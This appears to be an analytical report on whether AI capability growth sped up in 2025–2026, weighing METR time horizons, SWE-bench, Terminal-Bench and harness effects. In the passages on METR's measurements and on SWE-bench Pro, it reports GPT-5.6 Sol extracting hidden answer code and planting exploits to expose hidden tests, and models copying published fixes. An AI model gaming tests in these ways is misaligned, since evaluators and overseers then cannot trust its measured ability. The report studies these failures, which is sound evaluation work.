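Code also gives models a more direct route into other work. The Center for AI Safety runs the RLI with coding agents and gives them a tool for clicking and typing in ordinary programs. These agents can often write a script to produce an animation or edit a sound file, so a model that improves at programming also improves at those tasks. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes a film that Fable 5.2 made entirely with code from a single request, and judges it to be at the level of a human expert attempting the same thing. This is one person's impression of one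 film, but it shows how software skill can carry over to work outside software.

The most striking evidence that gains carry over to other fields comes from robotics. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a benchmark that uses a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1, released ten weeks earlier. According to the article, the new model improved even on robotics tasks it had never explicitly trained for, though outsiders can't check what was in the training data. Because a simulator can record whether the robot succeeded, the result is evidence of carry-over from one checkable field to another. It doesn't show that gains also carry over to work that needs human judgement.

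The RLI is more relevant on that point, and Fable 5.2 scored nearly twice as high on it as any earlier model, but people still judged its work worse than the freelancer's on almost 59% of the projects. The hardest projects, such as a 3D model of a house that has to look right from every side, need many files to be consistent with one another. The Center for AI Safety also found in July that models still could not do some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, including transcribing music and testing a fast-moving game by playing it. Both are difficult to do by writing code.

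Results on Epoch's office tasks support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models, which lead the ECI, and four others. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. If skills carried over completely, the best general models should have been able to do this work. But partial carry-over would also explain the failures, since a model can improve quickly and still fall short of a fixed standard.

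AI models may be improving at office work because companies train them for it directly, paying experts to write examples and marking schemes, rather than because gains in coding carry over. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra to follow the templates that professionals use for slides, spreadsheets and documents. If direct training explains most of the gains, each new kind of work will need its own expensive effort, and progress outside software will come one field at a time. If carry-over explains most of them, progress on human-judged work should speed up soon after progress on coding does, including on work that no company has trained for.

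## What measurements of task length show

METR's time horizons are the obvious place to look for a second speed-up on checkable tasks, because the series goes back to GPT-2, from 2019, and a program can mark every task in the current set. The table gives the 50% horizons of seven models. Its last column shows which values are from before 3 March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in its calculations.

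| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Interval | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | Before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 hours | Before |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | Before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | Before |
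| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | After |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | – | After |

The mistake was that METR's fitting method penalised steep success curves, so each model's success seemed to fall slightly too gradually as tasks got longer (METR, 2026). This raised the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones, which made the trend look a little too steep. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and Opus 4.5's fell from 5.3 hours to 4.9. But even 20% is only a third of a doubling, or about four weeks of progress at the recent pace.

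The horizon doubled about every six months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about every three months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, it doubled every 3.4 months, or slightly faster if the correction also lowers GPT-5's value. The series therefore shows a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models, but no clear second speed-up in the six months after GPT-5.

The jump in February followed a slow autumn, in which the horizon grew by only about half between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that Opus 4.6 had twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, which had come out only two months earlier. Without the slow autumn for context, that looks like a sudden acceleration, and many people got that impression at the time.

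The measurement of Mythos Preview doesn't show whether the trend held steady or the pace doubled, because METR could only establish that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours. Starting from the 12 hours of Opus 4.6, two months of growth would give about 17 hours with a doubling time of 131 days, 19 hours with 89 days, and 31 hours with 45 days, all above that minimum.

### Doubling times and the choice of tasks

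In January 2026, METR replaced its original 170 tasks with a larger set of 228 and calculated doubling times for both. They depend a great deal on the year in which the fit begins:

| Start of fit | Old tasks | Growth per year | New tasks | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold | 89 days | 17-fold |

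(METR didn't retest the models from before 2023, so both fits from 2019 use the old values for those models.)

The fit from 2019 also includes the fast growth of 2024 and 2025, so the difference between the earlier and later pace is larger than the table shows. All the fits end with Opus 4.5, in November 2025, so the 89-day figure is evidence of the speed-up that began in 2024 but can't show whether another began in late 2025. METR gives no interval for the 89-day figure. The interval for the 131-day figure is 107 to 161 days, which is equivalent to 4.8-fold to 10.6-fold growth a year.

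METR made the new set by adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing the description or human time of another 53. Most of the tasks it removed or changed were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. Estimated horizons then fell for older models and rose for newer ones. The estimate for the first version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. OpenAI released these two models 877 days apart. Between their releases, the horizon doubled every 188 days on the old tasks and every 148 days on the new ones.

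Part of the speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. Growth since 2024 was 1.8 times as fast as the average since 2019 on the old set, and 2.2 times as fast on the new set. About a third of the speed-up on the new set therefore appeared only with the revision. METR considers the new set better, so this third isn't necessarily an error. But METR also thinks the added tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the new set measures a slightly different trend.

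For the autumn of 2025, the revision had the opposite effect and made growth look slower. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled every 102 days on the old tasks and every 188 days on the new ones. The old tasks, which METR no longer uses, therefore show more sign of a second speed-up, but neither figure is reliable because the models came out less than four months apart.

METR switched its testing software at the same time to Inspect, a system developed by the UK AI Security Institute. This change had much less effect. When METR ran three models on the new tasks in both systems, each model's horizon was nearly the same in both.

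### Where the measurements run out

To measure a model's horizon well, METR needs many tasks that the model can do and many that it can't. By February 2026, METR was running out of tasks that models couldn't do. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, an essay by a forecaster who works at METR, reports that METR's set had 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

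This is why the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end is barely above Opus 4.5's horizon, and the upper end is more than 13 times that horizon. Both models took the same tasks, so it is much more certain that Opus 4.6 did better than it is how large the gap was. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

The problem is worse for stronger models. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and none takes more than 30. When METR added Mythos Preview to its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable. As of its May update, the tracker also had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, and METR cautions readers against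 treating it as a complete record of the best models.

The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain. METR has timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. It calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. With errors that large, the tasks with the longest estimates will tend to be overestimated. Correcting for this might reduce the 50% horizons of the strongest models by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

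A few tasks can also account for most of a jump in measured horizon. METR recalculated the horizons without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the set. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks, including one that Opus 4.6 completed on every attempt after Opus 4.5 had always failed it.

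Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. But if Opus 4.5's time horizon is kept at about 4.9 hours, the doubling time between the two models is 56 days using all the tasks and roughly 130 days using only the private ones. The steepest part of METR's series therefore depends on very few tasks.

Cheating makes some recent results almost meaningless. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

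Depending on how METR counted the model's cheating attempts, its 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours. The lowest and highest values are 4.6 doublings apart, which is over a year of progress even at the 89-day pace. The Decoder reports that METR considers none of these values a reliable measure of the model's ability. Cheating could also distort the trend. If newer models cheat more and METR misses some of it, measured horizons will rise faster than ability.

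Adding longer tasks would help, but the scale may stop working properly at that length. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* argues that people can't usefully divide a one-hour task, such as debugging one failing test, but can divide a month's work into parts. Most software projects that take many months may be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, a model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, given good enough records and other copies of itself to manage the work.

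The horizon would then rise sharply without a matching jump in the model's skill. One of the forecaster's colleagues has therefore proposed measuring long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need. The forecaster doubts that dividing a long task would work completely, because splitting a six-month project into parts that need no shared understanding might itself take two months.

Other critics object to using human time as a measure for tasks of any length. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises METR's careful work on the tasks but calls the chart's premise flawed, partly because METR equates a problem's difficulty with the time an expert needs to solve it. One of the tasks, a payment system that has to match transactions across time zones and currencies, took people almost 24 hours on average.

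Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that the people METR timed were a small and unrepresentative sample, and that the tasks are unrealistic. Few penalize mistakes, and none involves working with others. These are good reasons not to assume that a model with a 12-hour horizon can replace a person for 12 hours. They matter less to whether progress is accelerating, unless these problems cause larger errors for long tasks than for short ones. That is hard to check because METR has few human times for long tasks.

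### Success half the time or four times in five

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that Mythos Preview exhausted METR's tasks only at an arbitrary and low standard, and that the tasks still leave plenty of room to measure progress if models have to succeed 80% of the time. This is right, and it makes the 80% horizon attractive for measuring recent models, because that horizon falls among tasks of a few hours, where METR has more data.

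But the 80% horizon is more sensitive to the shape of the fitted curve. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them. The standard curve predicts almost no such failures unless it is shallow, so a few of them flatten the whole curve. A flatter curve drops below 80% at a shorter task length and below 50% at a longer one.

METR shows the effect by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passes every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubles, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon falls from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results are strictly better. Across the reasonable curves METR tried, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varies by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2.

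In METR's tests on held-out tasks, the most accurate version of the curve-fitting method gave every model a curve of the same steepness. This makes the 80% horizon a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so both have the same doubling time. Any difference between their trends in METR's standard results may therefore be mostly noise.

The difference may be genuine on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 23% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in March 2026 and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%.

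METR's formula can convert these numbers into rough horizons if the two groups are treated as 2.8-hour and 5.7-hour tasks. The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% horizon grew less because success rates improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success against task length.

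The 80% figures are far below the range of the data, so they could easily be wrong. Naam also gets 16 minutes for OpenAI's 80% horizon, but he adjusts the data for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, so the exact match is partly luck. He puts Google's at about nine minutes. Extrapolating METR's trend gives a horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Naam concludes that progress on real work is much slower than METR's chart implies, which seems right for work that has to succeed 80% of the time. At 50%, progress in the same company's records seems not much slower than in METR's series.

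### The advance test of Mythos Preview

Before METR had published a result for Mythos Preview, Todd set out what would count as an acceleration. METR's horizons had so far correlated well with Anthropic's AECI, so he used the model's AECI score to estimate its horizons. He expected a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, which METR couldn't have measured, and an 80% horizon of about six hours. He wrote that an 80% horizon of that length would mean six months of progress in two months.

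METR measured the model's 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes (Naam gives four hours), almost a full doubling short of Todd's six-hour mark. Todd puts the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 at one hour, so six hours would have been 2.6 doublings, whereas 3 hours 6 minutes is 1.6. If 2.6 doublings represent six months of progress, 1.6 represent nearly four. Taken literally, these figures mean the 80% horizon still grew about twice as fast as usual between the two models.

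The weak point in this calculation is the one-hour 80% horizon for Opus 4.6. It is a twelfth of the model's 50% horizon, while Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were usually a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizon. METR's experiment with the short tasks gave a little over two hours, which fits the usual ratio much better. If the horizon was two hours for Opus 4.6 and 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, it grew by 0.6 of a doubling in two months, which almost exactly matches the trend of doubling every 89 days. However, the same adjustment might also raise the value for Mythos Preview, and the faster growth would then remain.

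The result is therefore evidence against a tripling of the pace on METR's tasks, but it doesn't show whether the pace held steady or doubled. It also weakens the link between METR's horizons and the AECI, since the 80% horizon predicted from the correlation was almost twice as long as the one METR found. According to Naam, Todd has since used Anthropic's index to estimate that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Such estimates rely on the same correlation, at lengths where it can't be checked with METR's old tasks.

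### Cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measures the horizon separately for cybersecurity tasks. It first estimated that this horizon doubled every eight months, or grew 2.8-fold a year. It then revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year, and later models exceeded that trend.

This is a clearer sign of recent acceleration than anything in METR's series. But a few strong models can greatly change the doubling time estimated from a short series, so part of the revision may reflect a poor first estimate.

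Acceleration can also appear in a narrow set of tasks well before it appears in a broad one. Suppose that horizons in ten kinds of work all double every six months, and then one of them starts doubling every three. A test of that skill alone would show a rise from 2 doublings a year to 4, but a test that weights all ten equally would show a rise from 2 to only 2.2, which METR could hardly detect with its present confidence intervals. METR's tasks cover software engineering and machine learning as well as cybersecurity, so a jump in hacking ability alone would have a limited effect on the overall measurement.

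Tasks in a single field tend to require the same skills. A model that learns to exploit a common type of security flaw may suddenly pass many tasks it used to fail. A test limited to one field will show such a gain quickly but will overstate how much the model has improved at other work.

### METR's tasks since the autumn

By September, METR had stopped relying only on its old set of tasks to evaluate the strongest models. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on just five tasks to see how well it handled long, difficult research work. One was a low-budget version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments.

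The 20 November update by Kinniment and colleagues includes a new version of the time-horizon chart. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, explains that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

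Exponential growth means a constant doubling time, so the update doesn't obviously support a growth rate that keeps rising. It is still compatible with a single increase in the rate in late 2025, because growth at the new rate would also be exponential. To test for that increase, METR would need results on the new tasks for models from both before and after late 2025. Joining the old horizons to the new ones wouldn't be enough, because the two sets of tasks differ.

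## What coding, terminal and tool-use benchmarks show

METR's new tasks have no history yet, so they can't show whether the pace of progress changed. Older benchmarks for coding, terminals and other tools have a longer record, because companies and outside testers have run dozens of models on the same few hundred tasks. But scores depend heavily on the benchmark version and on the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and memory and sets how many attempts it gets. A change in either can look like progress, so a trend line needs scores from one version and one harness.

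### What SWE-bench asks a model to do

The best-known coding benchmark, SWE-bench, dates from 2023 and uses real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, the model gets the text of the report and the project's code from just before a programmer solved the problem, and has to write a solution. Hidden tests then check that the solution works without breaking anything else, and the model gets credit only if every test passes.

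AI companies can build reinforcement learning exercises from the same ingredients, so gains from that training should appear here if they appear anywhere.

In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, with three reviewers per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. According to the *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard from Vals AI, a company that tests models, 455 of the 500 tasks would take a person less than an hour and only three would take more than four hours. Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro is a harder successor, with a public set of 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript.

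### Reading a jump of 57 points

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that frontier models' scores on SWE-bench Pro rose 57 percentage points in eight months, from 23.3% to 80.3%. On an S-curve, a percentage point doesn't represent the same improvement at every score level.

A model that goes from 50% to 55% cuts its failures from 50 in a hundred to 45. A model that goes from 90% to 95% halves its failures, and it does so on the hardest tasks in the set. Log-odds take account of this:

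log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the share of tasks passed, and the fraction inside the brackets is the number of successes per failure. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 to the log-odds, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75, nearly four times as much. On SWE-bench Pro, successes per failure rose 13.4-fold, from 0.30 to 4.08. The natural logarithm of 13.4 is 2.6, so the log-odds rose by 2.6.

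Equal steps on the ECI multiply the odds of success by the same factor, so steady progress on that index gives a straight line in log-odds. Near 100%, though, a few tasks can change the log-odds a lot. On a 500-task test, five extra failures lower the log-odds by 0.05 for a model at 70% and by 0.3 for a model at 97%.

SWE-bench Pro's gain of 2.6 units in eight months could reflect a steep S-curve rather than unusually fast progress. The gain would represent about 32 ECI points if the benchmark's curve were as steep as WeirdML's, and about 13 if it were as steep as ARC-AGI's. Steady progress at 14 points a year gives about 9 points in eight months, so the whole gain would fit the steady trend if SWE-bench Pro's curve were about 1.4 times as steep as ARC-AGI's.

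The two scores alone can't show whether the benchmark is steep or the models began improving faster. Scores from an earlier period could, because the benchmark's steepness would affect the pace of gains equally in both periods and cancel out when one pace is divided by the other. A benchmark that starts at the supposed breakpoint, such as the Remote Labor Index, has no earlier scores to compare.

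### The same model in different harnesses

The two scores may also come from different harnesses. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) tested several models on SWE-bench Pro in Terminus 2, a plain harness in which a model can only type commands. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% in Terminus 2 and 54.7% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness. OpenAI had announced a score of 57.7% for the model. The much smaller GPT-5.4 nano scored 37.4% in Terminus 2 and 52.1% in Codex. For GPT-5, the gap between the two harnesses was 25 points.

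If the harness used for the 23.3% result at the start of the eight months lowered the model's score by 25 points, the model would have scored 48.3% in a better harness, and the gain would shrink from 2.6 units to 1.5. In CAIS's uniform harness, scores rose from 51.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 56.7% for Opus 4.6, a gain of about 0.2 units in ten weeks. That is roughly 1 unit a year, a quarter of the pace that OpenAI's two scores imply.

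The most extreme recent example is from outside coding, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the model has to discover by playing. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two results for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in working memory. The foundation treats the 62.7% as the score to compare with other models. Anyone who compared the 99.9% with an older model's standard score would credit the new model with 37 points that came from the harness.

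Extra attempts have a similar effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 70.0% of SWE-bench Verified in Vals AI's plain harness, while Anthropic reported 77.2%. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 pushes coding SOTA, but its physics intuition still lags* (Buntz, 2025) reports that the figure rose to 82.0% with several parallel attempts and a method for choosing among them. The lowest and highest of these scores for the same model are 12 points apart. In Vals AI's harness, the top score among all models did not rise from 70.0% to 82.0% until spring 2026.

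### SWE-bench Verified in one harness

Vals AI ran 88 combinations of models and harnesses on all 500 Verified tasks. Most of these combinations used mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. The table shows some of the leading models in that harness.

| Model | Release | Tasks passed | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 69.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 76.4% | 1.17 |
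| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 78.8% | 1.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 82.6% | 1.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 88.6% | 2.05 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 95.0% | 2.94 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.0% | 3.48 |

The frontier rose by about 1 log-odds unit a year from GPT-5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by about 5 units a year from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Opus 5, a fivefold speed-up. Measured in percentage points, the speed-up was 2.3-fold, from 18 points a year to 43.

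Small gains in the table may be due to chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at Verified tasks from three models in two harnesses. A model's single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. That variation could account for the 2.4-point gain from Opus 4.5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not for the 18-point gain that followed.

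This is the sharpest acceleration on any measure so far, and it comes half a year after the bend METR found at Anthropic. The gain was especially large on longer tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 43% of the 42 tasks that take a person one to four hours, and Fable 5 passed 93%. But there are good reasons to suspect that much of the rise did not come from better coding.

The order of the models is one sign that scores on Verified reflect more than coding skill. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model that costs 4 cents a task, passed 93.0% of the tasks, while Opus 4.8, at $1.92 a task, passed 88.6%. But on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a newer and harder test of closely related work in a terminal, Luna scored only 14.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 21.1%.

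### Flawed tests and remembered answers

The other reason is that a model probably can't reach 97% by coding skill alone. OpenAI audited 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task. They found that 59.4% of the tasks had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass, even with a good solution.

In one task, the tests call a function named get_annotation, but that name doesn't appear in the bug report. A correct solution fails if it gives the function any other name. In another task, the original programmer fixed three problems at once. The model gets a description of only one of them, but the tests check all three.

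The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that passed every other task and none of these would score 83.6%. The top score was just below that level in April 2026 and rose above it in May. Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the flawed ones.

Models can pass such tasks by reproducing memorized answers, since the original projects are public and widely used in training. OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff had thought almost impossible. One required a parameter called edit_only, which the task description doesn't specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned that the parameter might have been added around version 4.1 of the software.

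OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. All three (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did this for one task when given only the task's ID.

Models may also look up the answer. A software project keeps a record of every change, so a test environment that includes the later part of that record contains the human solution. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a version of the test that removes this history and cuts off the internet. Vals AI runs tasks in isolated containers but doesn't mention removing the history. Or newer models may just be better at guessing the names a project's programmers would have chosen, which is a real but narrow skill.

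Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch's own series of scores also has a break in February 2026, when it upgraded the harness and raised the limits on how much text a model could use. Scores rose significantly, and Epoch retested key models. Combining the old and new scores would therefore show a jump in the same month that Opus 4.6 prompted talk of a new acceleration.

### SWE-bench Pro has the same problems

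When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It then audited SWE-bench Pro, using an automated filter to pick out 286 suspicious tasks and reviewing them in two separate ways. In one review, AI agents that could run the tests examined the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, which led to 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, being judged broken. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task, and 249 tasks, or 34.1%, were judged broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. The essay *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an independent audit of the whole benchmark, which found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

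Strict tests and vague descriptions lower scores by making good solutions fail. Tests that check too little, which the engineers found in 9.4% of the benchmark, raise scores by letting incomplete solutions pass. If 30% of the tasks are broken, about 512 are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% and passes 587 must have passed at least about 75 broken tasks.

Models can also raise their scores by copying published fixes. CAIS found that models in command-line harnesses could search a project's history or the web for the fix, and it blocked both in its own tests. Hyrax (2026) reports that Cursor, a company that makes coding software, concluded that Opus 4.8 had found the fix instead of working it out in 63% of its successful attempts. Without access to the history and the internet, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

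That drop is 0.9 units, or about a third of the 2.6-unit rise. If models got better at finding published answers during those eight months, a good part of the rise could come from better searching. The testing company Artificial Analysis had already stopped using SWE-bench Pro because of copying, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### Would anyone use the code?

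Passing the tests is also a lower standard than real projects apply. A programmer who wants to change an open-source project submits a pull request (PR), and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to Verified tasks, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

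Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human solutions that the projects had merged, and they approved only 68%. METR therefore treated 68% as a full score, so a model with 34% approval scores 50%.

Even after this correction, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests. Maintainers would not have merged about half of the solutions that passed the tests. Some of the rejected solutions were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some didn't solve the problem. METR doesn't regard this as a fixed limit on ability. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work, and better instructions would probably fix many of the faults.

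The gap between test scores and maintainer approval affects the measured pace of progress only if it changes over time. If maintainers rejected half of the passing solutions every year, the benchmark would overstate how good models are but still give the right trend. METR found that approval rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5). Among record-setting models, the difference was 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), and in one of the three projects approval rose faster. METR calls this weak evidence, which seems right.

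The study also reports how many of 95 tasks each of five models passed in a single harness, with the oldest model dating from June 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 30, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released fifteen months later, passed 63. That is a gain of about 1.1 units a year, close to the roughly 1 unit a year in Vals AI's harness from August 2025 to February 2026. Because the harnesses differ and 95 tasks is a small sample, this comparison could miss a moderate change in pace, but it would probably have shown a doubling in autumn 2025.

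Newer coding tests avoid some of these faults, but they have no long record of earlier scores. On FrontierSWE v2, Hindustan Times reports 69.9% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 56.3% for Fable 5.1, a gain of 0.6 log-odds units in ten weeks. GPT-6 Astra had already reached 65.5%, so the highest of these scores rose by only 0.2 units.

Coding benchmark results up to February 2026 fit steady progress better than acceleration. Later scores suggest a large speed-up, but they rose through a range where memorisation and copying affect scores as much as skill does. These benchmarks therefore can't show whether progress in spring and summer 2026 accelerated or continued the earlier trend.

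### Working in a terminal

Terminal-Bench gives a model a written instruction and a small simulated computer that it controls by typing commands. One task described in Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* provides laser measurements of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and asks the model to fit curves to two peaks in the data and write four numbers for each peak to a file. A program then checks the result. Other tasks include training models, configuring systems and finding security flaws, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026).

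The benchmark began in 2025 with 80 tasks. Version 2.0, from November 2025, has 89 tasks, and three more versions followed in 2026. Scores from different versions do not form a continuous series.

In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1, which repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. Some had relied on outside software that had since changed, and some allowed too little time or computing power. One task's instructions specified a query in one database language, but its tests required another. Opus 4.6, in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, scored 12.1 points higher on the repaired version, although neither the model nor the harness had changed.

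The next version, 3.0, has the opposite problem, because its 74 much harder tasks lower scores. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0. Less obviously, the same improvement raises scores by different amounts on the two versions. Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 4.9 percentage points, or 0.32 log-odds units, on version 2.1, and by 12.7 points, or 0.65 units, on version 3.0. The improvement looks twice as large on the newer test, even in log-odds. An analyst who measured the pace of progress on version 2.1 in spring and on version 3.0 in summer would find that it had doubled, even if it had not changed.

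Terminal-Bench 4.0 removed another eight tasks, fixed 19 and gave every task an eight-hour limit. Its developers now use version numbers to show when scores are no longer comparable, and a new first digit means every model must be retested.

The longest usable series is for Terminal-Bench 2.1 run in Terminus 2. The scores for Gemini 3 Pro come from Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, those for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 from Terminal-Bench's leaderboard, and the last three scores from Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*.

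| Model | Release | Tested by | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Terminal-Bench | 73.9% | 1.04 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Terminal-Bench | 78.2% | 1.28 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Terminal-Bench | 80.4% | 1.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Vals AI | 85.8% | 1.80 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Vals AI | 87.3% | 1.93 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Vals AI | 87.6% | 1.96 |

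The first three scores rise by about 0.7 units a year, and the last three by about 0.8. Scores jump by 0.4 units in about a month between the two groups, at the point where the tester changes. If the jump is real, progress after June was nearly three times as fast as before.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4% on Terminal-Bench 3.0 and Fable 5 scored 33.8%, each in its maker's own harness. A gap of more than 5 points between them on an easier and less steep test would therefore be surprising, and differences between the models would probably explain only part of it, if any. Two testers can also get different results with the same harness if their servers differ. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that changing the computing power available to each task was enough to shift Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores by 6 points.

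The choice of harness changes which releases count as progress. In the Terminus 2 harness, Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 by 2.2 points. In their makers' own harnesses, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% and Fable 5 scored 83.1%, so the top score didn't rise between April and June.

It is unclear how far these results apply to ordinary terminal work. *TerminalWorld* (2026), which proposes a rival benchmark, argues that the tasks in existing tests often differ from what developers do, so a high score may be a poor guide to performance on routine jobs.

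The terminal scores favour a steady pace since November 2025, though not strongly. They can't rule out a speed-up that began a month or two earlier, because the series has no scores from before then.

### Using a computer and a browser

OSWorld tests whether a model can use an ordinary desktop computer. The model is given a request, such as to edit a spreadsheet, and a view of the screen. It responds by moving the mouse, clicking and typing, and a script then checks the state of the files and programs. WebArena runs similar tests in a browser, on working copies of sites such as a shop and a forum.

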